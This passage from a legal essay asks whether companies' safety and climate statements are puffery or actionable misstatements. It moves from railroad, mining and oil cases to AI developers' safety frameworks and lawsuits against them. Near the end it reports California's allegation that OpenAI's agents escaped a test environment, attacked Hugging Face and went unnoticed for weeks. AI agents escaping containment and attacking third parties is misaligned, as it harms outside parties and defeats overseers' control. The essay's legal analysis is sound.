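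In 2023 the Second Circuit decided that Goldman had met this burden and ordered the trial court to decertify the class. It thought the bank's general statements were too poor a match for the detailed accusations that followed. By the same reasoning, investors would have trouble connecting "sustainability is central to our business" with a later fall in the share price caused by news of illegal dumping. They would have a better case if the company had said it treated all its waste.

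The Exxon case shows that a claim over a specific statement can fail at this stage too. Two weeks after the Second Circuit's ruling, Kinkeade refused to certify a class for the carbon-cost claims because Exxon had rebutted the presumption of reliance, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. Both sides had submitted *event studies*, which compare a share's price movement after news with the movement expected from the wider market. Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm that represented Exxon, says the judge found that the alleged misstatements about climate accounting had not affected the share price.

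Kinkeade did certify a class for claims about Exxon's Canadian oil sands and its gas assets in the Rocky Mountains. In May 2026 a Dallas jury unanimously found for Exxon (Shrake, 2026, *Dallas Jury Clears ExxonMobil in Securities Fraud Case*). The verdict did not resolve whether Exxon had misstated its carbon costs, because the class claims at trial were about the value and profitability of its assets.

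A suit over a precise climate statement can therefore survive a motion to dismiss and still fail as a class action. Exxon's shareholders may have cared so much more about the price of oil that a change in an assumed carbon cost made no detectable difference. They would then have little to recover, even if the company's statement was false.

### Todd's proposal to let juries decide

Jeff Todd, a business law professor, argues in *The Form of ESG Securities Fraud* (2026) that judges dismiss too many suits over environmental, social and governance (ESG) statements, and do so inconsistently. His main example is the 2015 collapse of a Brazilian dam owned by a joint venture of the mining companies BHP and Vale. Investors sued both companies over similar safety assurances. One judge thought BHP had repeated its assurances so often that a jury might find them material, while another dismissed Vale's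 general assurances as puffery.

The judge in the Vale case treated more detailed statements about how the company monitored its dams as potentially misleading, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. But Todd is right that the result can depend heavily on whether a judge reads a sentence alone or with the text around it.

Todd makes this criticism of the Enviva ruling. On a 2018 call with investors, Keppler described sustainability as the foundation of the business and then mentioned the system Enviva used to trace its wood. Todd thinks investors could have taken the two statements together to mean that Enviva actually used sustainable practices, so the judge should not have dismissed them as vague.

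Todd proposes three steps for deciding whether an ESG statement is material:

1. The judge dismisses claims over obvious exaggerations and applies the safe harbor to statements about the future. Papa John's, for example, once said that "our most important ingredient is our people", which no investor would take literally.
2. For the remaining statements, the judge considers where they appeared. A jury decides whether statements in voluntary documents, such as sustainability reports, are material. The judge can decide this for documents the law requires, such as annual reports to the SEC.
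3. If a company has repeated a general statement in different ways, a jury may need to consider it even if it appeared in a required document.

Todd bases the second step on a theory of rhetoric. Companies write sustainability reports to persuade, and general statements can help by preparing readers for more specific ones. Companies fill in SEC forms mainly because they have to. Todd therefore thinks the persuasive effect of a voluntary report depends more on context than that of an SEC form does, and that a jury should assess that context.

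One objection is that this would punish companies for disclosing more than they have to. Suppose a company writes "we manage our forests responsibly" in both its annual SEC report and its sustainability report. A judge could dismiss a claim over the statement in the annual report but would have to leave a claim over the same statement in the sustainability report to a jury. Since securities cases that survive pretrial motions almost always settle, the company's lawyers might well tell it to shorten the sustainability report. Todd notes that 479 companies in the S&P 500 issue reports on sustainability or ESG, so even a small effect on each could add up to a substantial loss of information.

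Todd has a partial answer. An investor would still have to plead falsity and scienter in detail, so a company would not face a trial just because it had published a report. Under his approach, the Section 10(b) claims against Enviva's officers would still have failed for lack of scienter. A net-zero target with good warnings would also keep its safe harbor, even in a voluntary report. The proposal would mainly affect descriptions of what a company is doing now, and it seems less worrying that a company might have to word those more carefully.

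The current approach also discourages useful disclosure. Lawyers often advise companies to keep their sustainability reports vague, because vague statements are easier to defend as puffery. If vagueness no longer guaranteed an early dismissal, a company would have less reason to write "we manage our forests responsibly" instead of reporting how much land it had replanted. Some companies would publish the figure and others would publish nothing, but Todd offers no evidence about which would be more common.

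The distinction between voluntary and required documents is harder to defend. Todd would let judges dismiss claims over required filings more readily than claims over voluntary ones, yet he cites evidence that investors prefer ESG information in required filings because they consider it more reliable. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court similarly reasoned that investors expect more care behind a formal filing than behind a casual remark. Investors may also discount a voluntary sustainability report because the company wrote it to persuade them.

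Judges could fix much of the inconsistency without this line by treating the type of document as one part of the context. The Second Circuit has said that a judge should dismiss a claim as immaterial only if the statement is so obviously unimportant that reasonable people could not disagree about its importance. If judges applied that test strictly, a jury might get to consider Keppler's description of Enviva's tracing system, while a claim based on a bare statement that sustainability was important could still fail wherever the company published it.

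## How courts have read safety promises in other industries

Safety promises resemble what AI developers publish more than climate targets do, because most of them describe how a company is handling a danger now, not what it will have achieved by 2040. They should therefore be easier to check, but companies often word them very generally, and courts disagree about whether a reasonable person would rely on such general statements. Two groups of investors sued the railroad Norfolk Southern over similar safety assurances, and only one group's case survived a motion to dismiss.

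On February 3, 2023, a 149-car Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later the company deliberately detonated tank cars of vinyl chloride, a flammable chemical, which sent a toxic plume over the area. Both groups of investors blamed cost-cutting, alleging that Norfolk Southern had reduced staff and skimped on inspections while telling them that its railroad was safe.

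### The bondholders' seven statements

The bondholders sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act over the offering documents for seven of Norfolk Southern's notes. They did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them, but Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, still dismissed the suit in February 2025. On appeal, the bondholders abandoned most of their claims and challenged only seven statements, according to WilmerHale, the law firm that represented the company. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against them a year later in *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp* (2026).

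The court held that four of Norfolk Southern's statements were puffery because they were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. The company had said that its business model was designed to assure "safe, efficient, and reliable" operations, that safety was "a way of life", that it remained committed to protecting its employees, and that safety was "core to our business strategy". The bondholders pointed out that other railroads made similar statements, but the court took this as further evidence that no investor would pay attention to such statements.

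The bondholders also argued that safety was unusually important for a railroad that is legally obliged to carry hazardous materials. The court replied that this argument confused a statement's importance with its materiality. It also did not matter whether Norfolk Southern was making its railroad less safe at the time, because under an earlier Second Circuit ruling, a statement this general is immaterial even if the company knew it was false. The court suggested that the result might have been different if the company had specifically linked its safety practices to its finances or clearly distinguished itself from named competitors.

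The other three statements were partly specific, but the bondholders had not alleged that the specific parts were false:

- Norfolk Southern said it displayed its "I am Coming Home" safety message prominently in its yards and shops. Nobody alleged that it didn't.
- It said it provided hands-on and simulation training. The complaint called its six-week program a "cram course", which in the court's view only confirmed that a program existed.
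- It said its board had set up a safety committee in 2020 to monitor compliance. The bondholders did not allege that the committee was missing or had failed to do this.

The court read the training statement very narrowly. The bondholders had not alleged that the hands-on or simulation parts were missing, and the court found nothing else that obliged the company to say more about its safety practices. But an investor who learns that a railroad trains its workers by simulation will probably assume that the training is adequate, so the statement would be a half-truth if the training were a cram course. On the court's reasoning, a company can advertise a real but poor safety program without legal risk, as long as it describes only the program's existence and features.

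The order is not a binding precedent, though other courts can consider it.

### The shareholders' case in Georgia

The shareholders sued under Section 10(b), which is harder to satisfy because it required them to allege intent or recklessness in detail. On March 24, 2025, less than a month after Kaplan's dismissal, Judge Steven Grimberg of the Northern District of Georgia refused to dismiss any part of their case.

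All of the challenged statements therefore survived. Some were nearly as general as those in New York. Bucks County Employees Retirement System's *Consolidated Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024) challenges, for instance, statements that safety was a core value and a business imperative. But according to Kessler Topaz, one of the shareholders' law firms, they also relied on the company's frequent claim that it was adopting its new strategy "without sacrificing safety".

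That claim is more informative than it looks because the strategy, *precision scheduled railroading*, aims to cut costs by running fewer and longer trains, and an obvious worry is that the savings come at the expense of safety. Kessler Topaz's *Norfolk Southern Corporation* summarizes the allegations, which include nearly doubling the length and weight of trains, delaying maintenance and cutting jobs essential to safe operation. An investor who heard "without sacrificing safety" could reasonably conclude that the company had found its savings elsewhere. That inference comes close to the link between safety and finances that the Second Circuit found missing.

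Judge Grimberg also cited the "heightened importance of safety" to investors in a dangerous industry, according to Robbins Geller's *Investors’ Suit Against Norfolk Southern Presses Ahead*, an announcement by another of the shareholders' law firms. The Second Circuit rejected essentially the same argument. Bloomberg Law's *Norfolk Must Battle Lawsuit After Ohio Derailment Stock Fall* (2025) reports that Grimberg hesitated to call the statements non-actionable because the shareholders had made "substantial allegations". He also thought the claims specific enough to be material, according to Law360's *Bucks County Employees Retirement System et al. v. Norfolk Southern Corporation*.

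The shareholders had unusually good evidence of what the executives knew. The former chief executive Alan Shaw had admitted that the company's near-term focus was "solely on profits". Grimberg called the inference that the executives knew the truth "not only strong, but overwhelming", because the alleged neglect was a top-down policy across the railroad and "discoverable by anyone who cared to look".

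That last phrase could also help the company. If anyone could have discovered the problem, investors may already have known about it, in which case the statements could not have misled them. The Enviva judge dismissed claims about whole trees for that reason. But Grimberg may have meant only that the executives could easily have found out. A shareholder can read about longer trains in the news but can't inspect the company's maintenance records.

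Grimberg distinguished Kaplan's ruling partly because the shareholders seemed to have made arguments the bondholders had not. The Second Circuit ruled later, in February 2026, on the same day the shareholders asked Grimberg to certify a class. *Norfolk Slams Investors' Cert. Bid In Rail Safety Claims Suit* (Kim, 2026) reports that Norfolk Southern opposed certification in April, arguing that the lead plaintiffs' claims were atypical and that they could not adequately represent people who bought shares after the derailment. The company also argued that Supreme Court precedent undercut the theory that its statements had inflated the share price, according to Law360's *Norfolk Southern Says Precedent Undermines Derailment Suit*. That precedent is probably *Goldman Sachs*, so the company may be able to rely again on the generality of its statements, after failing to win dismissal on that ground.

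By late November 2026 the shareholders' lawyers had set a deadline for investors to exclude themselves. Such a deadline normally comes after a court certifies the class, but WSB-TV's *Law firms preparing class action lawsuit against Norfolk Southern, set exclusion deadline* (2026) still describes the case as a proposed class action. Norfolk Southern denies all the claims, and no court has decided whether its statements misled anyone.

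### Assurances after an earlier accident

Three older disputes involved companies that had already had a fatal accident and were telling investors what they had learned from it.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An outside panel then criticized the company's *process safety*, meaning its prevention of fires, explosions and major leaks. BP told investors that it was carrying out the panel's recommendations and introducing a single safety management system across its operations. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Investors alleged that the system did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as the Deepwater Horizon.

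In 2012, Keith Ellison, a federal judge in Houston, dismissed part of the investors' case but let some claims about the safety reforms proceed. Whether a new safety system applies to a particular rig is a factual question, while a company's general commitment to safety is hard to disprove. The earlier accidents also gave investors a reason to care whether the system applied.

Ellison then refused to certify a class for the safety claims, which came from investors who had bought before the spill. He did certify a class for investors who bought after it and said BP had understated how much oil was escaping. The Fifth Circuit affirmed both decisions in 2015. The pre-spill investors wanted to recover the loss caused by the accident itself, on the theory that BP had hidden the size of the risk. But some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, and the court saw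 no way to decide that for the whole class at once. The claims over Exxon's carbon costs also failed at class certification.

After a fire killed two miners at one of its West Virginia mines in 2006, the coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and cited its rate of injuries causing lost workdays, which it said was better than the industry average. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Investors alleged that Massey had underreported its injuries and ignored serious, repeated safety violations. Federal investigators concluded that the mine had kept two sets of records and left hazards out of the official set.

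In 2012 Irene Berger, a federal judge in West Virginia, rejected Massey's argument that its safety statements were puffery and let the suit proceed. Massey's reported injury rate made this an easier case than Norfolk Southern's, because investors could use it to compare Massey with other mining companies and the plaintiffs could try to disprove it. The suit later settled for $265 million.

Prosecutors found it much harder to punish the general assurances as crimes. They charged Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, with lying to investors and regulators over the company's statements after the explosion that it did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. The acquittal does not show that the statements were true, because a criminal conviction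 requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Vale had an even more direct warning in 2015, when a dam it owned jointly with BHP collapsed near the Brazilian city of Mariana. When Fabio Schvartsman became Vale's chief executive in 2017, he adopted the motto "Mariana never again". In January 2019 another Vale dam collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people.

Vale told investors that outside auditors had certified all of its dams as stable. The SEC sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had known for years that the Brumadinho dam did not meet international safety standards and had obtained its stability certificates by deceit. Vale settled the next year for $55.9 million. In a separate shareholder suit, a federal judge in Brooklyn let the main claims proceed in 2020.

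The certificates existed, as did Norfolk Southern's training program and safety committee, but readers would infer more from the certificates. They would take a certificate of stability to mean that an independent engineer had examined the dam and judged it safe, so evidence that the company manipulated the process undermines the whole statement. Investors who are told that a committee reviews safety compliance would infer much less about what the committee finds. Still, the bondholders might have done better by alleging that the committee never received honest information.

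### Uber's "safest ride" and Meta's child-safety statements

Norfolk Southern's bondholders might have had more success challenging a comparative safety claim. Uber told the public that it was committed to connecting riders to "the safest ride on the road" and to setting the strictest safety standards possible. Taxi companies in California sued under the Lanham Act, alleging that Uber's background checks were weaker than theirs because Uber did not fingerprint its drivers.

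In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber Technologies* (2015), Judge Jon Tigar let much of the suit proceed because he thought a reasonable consumer could read Uber's statements, in the context of its advertising, to mean that its rides were measurably safer than taxi rides. "Safest" is a superlative like "best," which courts usually dismiss, but people can count assaults and crashes, whereas they can't measure how good a pizza tastes. The words "committed to" did not protect Uber, although they helped Walmart defend statements about its seafood.

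Tigar dismissed claims over Uber's remarks to journalists because he did not consider them commercial speech. A company may therefore have more protection when an executive praises its safety in a newspaper interview than when it publishes the same praise on its website.

The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles had also sued Uber over its background checks. Uber settled in 2016 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $10 million and to stop advertising "the safest ride on the road".

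Dozens of states have sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over how it described its own research. Meta publishes reports showing that content breaking its rules makes up a very small share of what people view. The states allege that its internal surveys found harmful experiences to be much more common, especially among teenagers. Both could be accurate, since a user who sees hundreds of posts a day can encounter bullying every week even if almost all the posts are harmless. The states argue that parents would read the low percentage as a measure of how safe the service was. In October 2024 a federal judge in California let many of the states' consumer protection claims proceed.

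New Mexico sued Meta separately and took its case to trial. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, including by making false or misleading statements about safety, and set civil penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The jurors had seen internal documents and heard from former employees. Norfolk Southern's bondholders never had a chance to obtain that kind of evidence.

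### What separates a safety slogan from a safety representation

Measurable content is the most reliable of the factors that recur in these cases. Massey gave an injury rate, BP described the scope of a safety system, and Vale said all its dams had certificates. Uber's claim contained no number but could be tested by comparison. A specific statement must still conflict with the facts. The bondholders lost on Norfolk Southern's three most specific statements because they attacked the railroad's general safety instead of what the company had said.

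Investors learn little from "Safety is our priority" if every company in the industry says it. A similar statement is more informative after a refinery explosion or a dam collapse, because investors want to know whether the company has fixed the cause and may read repeated assurances as an answer. But repetition does not always help investors' claims, and the rulings on BHP and Vale after the 2015 dam collapse differed.

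The importance of safety to the business helped Norfolk Southern's shareholders in court but not its bondholders. The Second Circuit has a point that a vague statement does not become precise because its subject is important. Airline passengers care a great deal about safety, but they learn almost nothing when an airline says it cares too. The better version of the shareholders' argument is that investors in a dangerous business have a reason to look for reassurance, so a company that offers it in response to a particular worry gives them useful information.

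If a company knew facts that contradicted its statement, that is strong evidence of dishonesty, but it should not normally change what the statement meant. If "safety is a way of life" contains no information an investor can use, that is true whether or not the executives believe it.

Differences between the two Norfolk Southern cases partly reconcile the rulings. The shareholders challenged a claim about the safety of a specific cost-cutting strategy and relied on statements made over more than two years, while the bondholders relied only on offering documents. Jeff Todd's proposal to treat required filings more leniently than voluntary statements would lead to a similar result.

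But those differences can't explain why a statement that safety was a core value survived in Georgia while a statement that safety was core to the business strategy failed in New York. The courts also disagreed on whether the dangers of the industry make general safety statements more important to investors. Oddly, the shareholders succeeded under the law that demands more proof. Their strong evidence of intent should not have affected whether the statements were too vague, but it seems to have made Grimberg less willing to dismiss the statements as puffery.

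## AI developers' safety commitments under the same tests

AI developers give general assurances much like Norfolk Southern's, but they also publish *safety frameworks*, long documents that explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These describe how the developers test their models and when they would hold one back. No court appears to have ruled on whether a framework misled anyone, so the best guides are the cases on climate pledges and industrial safety.

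Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work in roughly the same way. Each company picks some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and applies stronger safeguards to any model that has one.

Frameworks became common after an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including these three, signed voluntary commitments. They promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for ignoring them. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, which does not make clear how many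 it already meets.

### From a slogan to a promise to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains most of the types of statement that courts have distinguished in climate cases. It took effect in July and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic's policy page. In it, the company separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

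Anthropic says that "mitigating the risks from our models is a top priority for us", which is the sort of statement the Second Circuit called puffery in the Norfolk Southern case. A company can have several top priorities, and no test would show that safety had stopped being one. Anthropic adds in the same sentence that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. This is slightly more informative, but it only commits the company to thinking about a pause. A plaintiff would probably need an internal document ruling out any pause, and even then some courts would dismiss the claim as too vague.

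Anthropic also says that it will "broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risks once AI can do most AI research. Uber lost its early bid to dismiss a claim over "the safest ride on the road" because people can count crashes and assaults. Anthropic's statement is closer to the slogan "Better Pizza" because there is no agreed way to measure how well a laboratory reduces the risk of a catastrophe. The statement is also an opinion about the future, so under *Omnicare* investors could challenge it if Anthropic's executives did not believe it or left out something important about its basis, such as an internal comparison that ranked the company behind its competitors.

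Anthropic's dated goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", are much easier to check. One, from February 2026, was to build a system by January 1, 2027, for finding *jailbreaks*, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The system had to find at least as many serious jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company said it had "moderate confidence" of success and a technical path in mind.

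This target is better hedged than most net-zero pledges. A plaintiff could not win just by showing that Anthropic had missed the date, because the company had admitted it might. But the goal implies that Anthropic meant to try, and the claim to have a technical path is a statement of present fact. Anthropic could therefore still be liable if it had no such path and nobody working on the project.

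Anthropic reported that it reached the goal in October, nearly three months early. The report may carry more legal risk than the goal, because "we completed this goal" is a statement about the past. Neither the hedges nor the word "goal" would help Anthropic if the comparison with the bug bounty were false.

Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. This promise is specific and easy to check, but courts may read it as narrowly as the Second Circuit read Norfolk Southern's statement that it had a training program, in which case a poor report published on time would satisfy it. The contents of the reports matter more. Anthropic promises to list the safeguards it has in place for each model covered, and a false entry on that list would be a misstatement of fact. If it later departs from a safeguard it has described, it promises only to track and report noteworthy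 changes.

The firmest-sounding promise is to pause under certain conditions. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic says it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research.

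Anthropic's promise to delay is specific enough to imply a real intention, and a court following the Coca-Cola ruling might let a suit proceed if the plaintiff plausibly alleged that Anthropic would never delay. Proving a breach would be much harder, because Anthropic itself decides whether its evidence about competitors is clear, whether the safety argument is strong and whether its lead is significant.

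OpenAI has already faced a dispute over a promise that applied immediately. Its framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released a model in this category apparently without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted the wording was "ambiguous".

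Whether that admission helps OpenAI depends on which law applies. In the Tenth Circuit, a word with several possible meanings may be too uncertain to be false. But the District of Columbia's consumer statute covers ambiguity that tends to mislead. A court there might ask what an ordinary reader would expect OpenAI to do before releasing the model, and treat OpenAI's own interpretation as only one possible reading.

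### Whether a framework helps to sell anything

The passages above might all fall outside consumer law if a court found them non-commercial. Developers write frameworks largely for policymakers, researchers and their own staff. In the TotalEnergies case, the Paris court treated a corporate manifesto as information about the company, partly because it did not appear where the company sold electricity. A framework on a developer's policy page looks similar.

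An AI developer's safety framework is more closely connected to its product than most net-zero pledges are. An oil company's wind farm is separate from its gasoline, while a safety framework describes how a developer tests and restricts the models it sells. That connection should be enough under the broader consumer laws, such as those of Massachusetts and the District of Columbia. It might not be enough under New York City's, unless the company also used the framework in its sales material. For example, if an Anthropic salesperson sent the framework to a hospital that was choosing a chatbot, the connection to a sale would be obvious.

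A promise about unreleased models is harder to classify. Customers cannot buy a model that is still in testing, so a company could argue that its statements about the testing describe research. Customers might reply that they are choosing a supplier as well as a model, and they care whether the supplier can control its experiments.

### How the promises have changed

Net-zero targets can stay on a website unchanged for decades. Anthropic's framework went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic publishes a log of the revisions, and at least three of them loosened a requirement:

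| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models for dangerous abilities every 3 months | Test every 6 months |
| May 2025 | Security standard did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Did not have to stop any sophisticated insider |
| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | No general promise to pause; delay if clearly ahead of competitors |

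Anthropic made the first change after finishing its latest tests three days late. It said the delay had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. That may be true, and three days is a trivial delay. The timing of the second change seems more awkward. Anthropic called the change minor, but made it eight days before first applying the security standard to a model.

The February 2026 rewrite was far more important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of ability to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Firstpost reported that Anthropic would "no longer abide by its commitment to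 pause" and that the company blamed greater competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. That is a reason for changing the policy, but it doesn't help a court determine what readers thought the old policy meant. Readers disagreed about that. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the document, but a reader could easily have remembered the commitment without noticing that reservation.

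Other developers have made their promises depend on what competitors do, too. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Google DeepMind said the same year that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

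The revisions have both weakened and strengthened the commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Whether announcing a change cures the earlier statement

A company that openly drops a promise is in a better position than one that abandons it but leaves it online. Readers of the new version have no reason to think the old promise still applies. A court would also have little reason to forbid a statement the company no longer makes. The Amsterdam court reached that conclusion about advertisements KLM had already withdrawn.

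The announcement gives Anthropic less protection against claims by people who acted on the old version. Suppose a business signed a two-year contract for Claude in 2025 partly because Anthropic had committed to pause if necessary. The business still relied on that commitment when it signed, whatever the new policy says. But a change of mind in 2026 does not show that the promise was false in 2025, just as missing a target does not show that a company never meant to reach it. The business would need evidence, such as drafts, board papers or emails about the rewrite, that Anthropic had already decided to abandon the commitment while still advertising it.

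Reserving the right to change a policy also has limits as a defense. Anthropic warns readers that its rules may change by calling its policy a "living document". Most readers would still assume that the company will follow the current rules until it replaces them, and that it won't replace them merely because they have become inconvenient. Anthropic encourages the second assumption for its goals with target dates by saying it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them. It doesn't say the same about the policy as a whole, and it can publish a new version the day it takes effect, so customers may get no notice.

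A pattern of loosening rules shortly before they would constrain a company could help show that it never meant to be bound by them. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety and security measures could keep up. That is some evidence that the company was willing to pause all along, although holding back a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting development, which the old policy also covered.

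### The suits over safety statements

State attorneys general have begun to sue AI developers over what the companies say about safety. Most of the claims in these suits concern ChatGPT's marketing and its effects on users, rather than the text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General accuses them of "falsely assuring users it was safe" while ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company. According to PPC Land, the ten-count complaint challenges the marketing of ChatGPT as reliable and child-friendly. Its claims include misrepresentation and violation of the state's deceptive-practices law.

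One allegation comes close to the framework. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for only a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". The Second Circuit took a similar complaint, that Norfolk Southern's training was a "cram course", as proof that a course existed. Florida will have a stronger claim if it can point to a statement about how thorough OpenAI's testing was.

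On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states rely on consumer protection laws and the common law (Kampmark, 2026, *Defective Products*). They say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety partly through its nonprofit status, its app's age ratings and a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

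The computing pledge most closely resembles a net-zero target. The states probably mean OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. The pledge specified a percentage and a period, so it was not puffery, and it concerned a resource that OpenAI controlled. Records of how the company allocated its chips should show whether it ever set the capacity aside. The claim is weakest on materiality, because a parent deciding whether a child may use ChatGPT has probably never heard of the pledge.

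California's suit, filed on November 16, 2026, is the closest of these to a test of safety commitments. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's public assurances of robust monitoring and secure testing environments were misleading, and that the company broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

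The state is suing for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under that law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the speaker did not mean to deceive.

Statements about monitoring describe what a company is doing now, so OpenAI will find it hard to defend them as aspirations. It could argue that "robust" is vague. California would presumably answer that a company with robust monitoring, in any reasonable sense, would notice a two-and-a-half-day cyberattack by hundreds of its own agents. According to the state, OpenAI has also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure would need context, because a company that watches closely may detect more minor incidents than one that doesn't.

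Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws. None of the state suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether a safety statement was misleading.

### A suit based on candor

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They use the same Unfair Competition Law as California but rely on nearly the opposite kind of statement. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes the companies' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe and says they "have been frank"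 about it.

The nonprofits also allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. Judge Becker used a similar idea in the Tyson case, but Tyson had advertised a target that implied a plan. In this case, the nonprofits mainly allege that the companies' conduct is itself unlawful, including developing AI that improves itself. A puffery defense would be irrelevant, since the nonprofits largely agree with what the companies said.

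Standing may be a bigger obstacle. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, though the state's highest court has counted staff time that an organization diverted to fight the challenged practice as such a loss. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on November 13 that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

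The suit complicates the advice that companies can protect themselves by being candid. A developer that warns about its own technology makes it harder for customers to claim that it hid the danger, but also gives evidence to anyone who argues that it should not build the technology at all.

### What OpenAI has argued so far

No AI company appears to have argued in court yet that a safety commitment was puffery or opinion, although trial court filings are hard to search and one may have done so. In three earlier cases, OpenAI relied on other defenses.

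An attorney in Hawaii sued OpenAI over what he called an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk to the state's residents. OpenAI invoked the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to elected officials (MLex, *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). Under that defense, the court would not have to decide what the commitments mean. The defense seems less suitable against a state enforcing an ordinary consumer law, because judges routinely decide whether statements are misleading.

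Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, claimed that it had broken an agreement to develop AI for the public good. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI replied that the messages he relied on were informal discussions about its mission, not a binding contract. This is the closest of the three to an aspirational-statement defense. But a consumer does not need a contract to sue over a misleading statement. The directors in *Edgington* were liable for misstating their intention to buy horses and vans, although they had no contract to buy them.

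In a privacy suit, a plaintiff quoted a report in which OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally". According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026), OpenAI pointed to its published policies, which tell users that their prompts may go to vendors. A developer could similarly cite the details of its safety framework to qualify a slogan. That argument would work better against a business customer that reviewed the documents than against a teenager who downloaded the app.

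Private injury suits could also make the puffery defense less important. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design, failure to warn and *negligent undertaking*, among other claims. Under the last theory, someone who takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or if people relied on the work. For instance, a developer that began monitoring conversations for signs of suicide might be liable for careless monitoring even if its marketing wasn't misleading.

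### Do the climate cases carry over?

The argument for treating safety commitments like climate pledges has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

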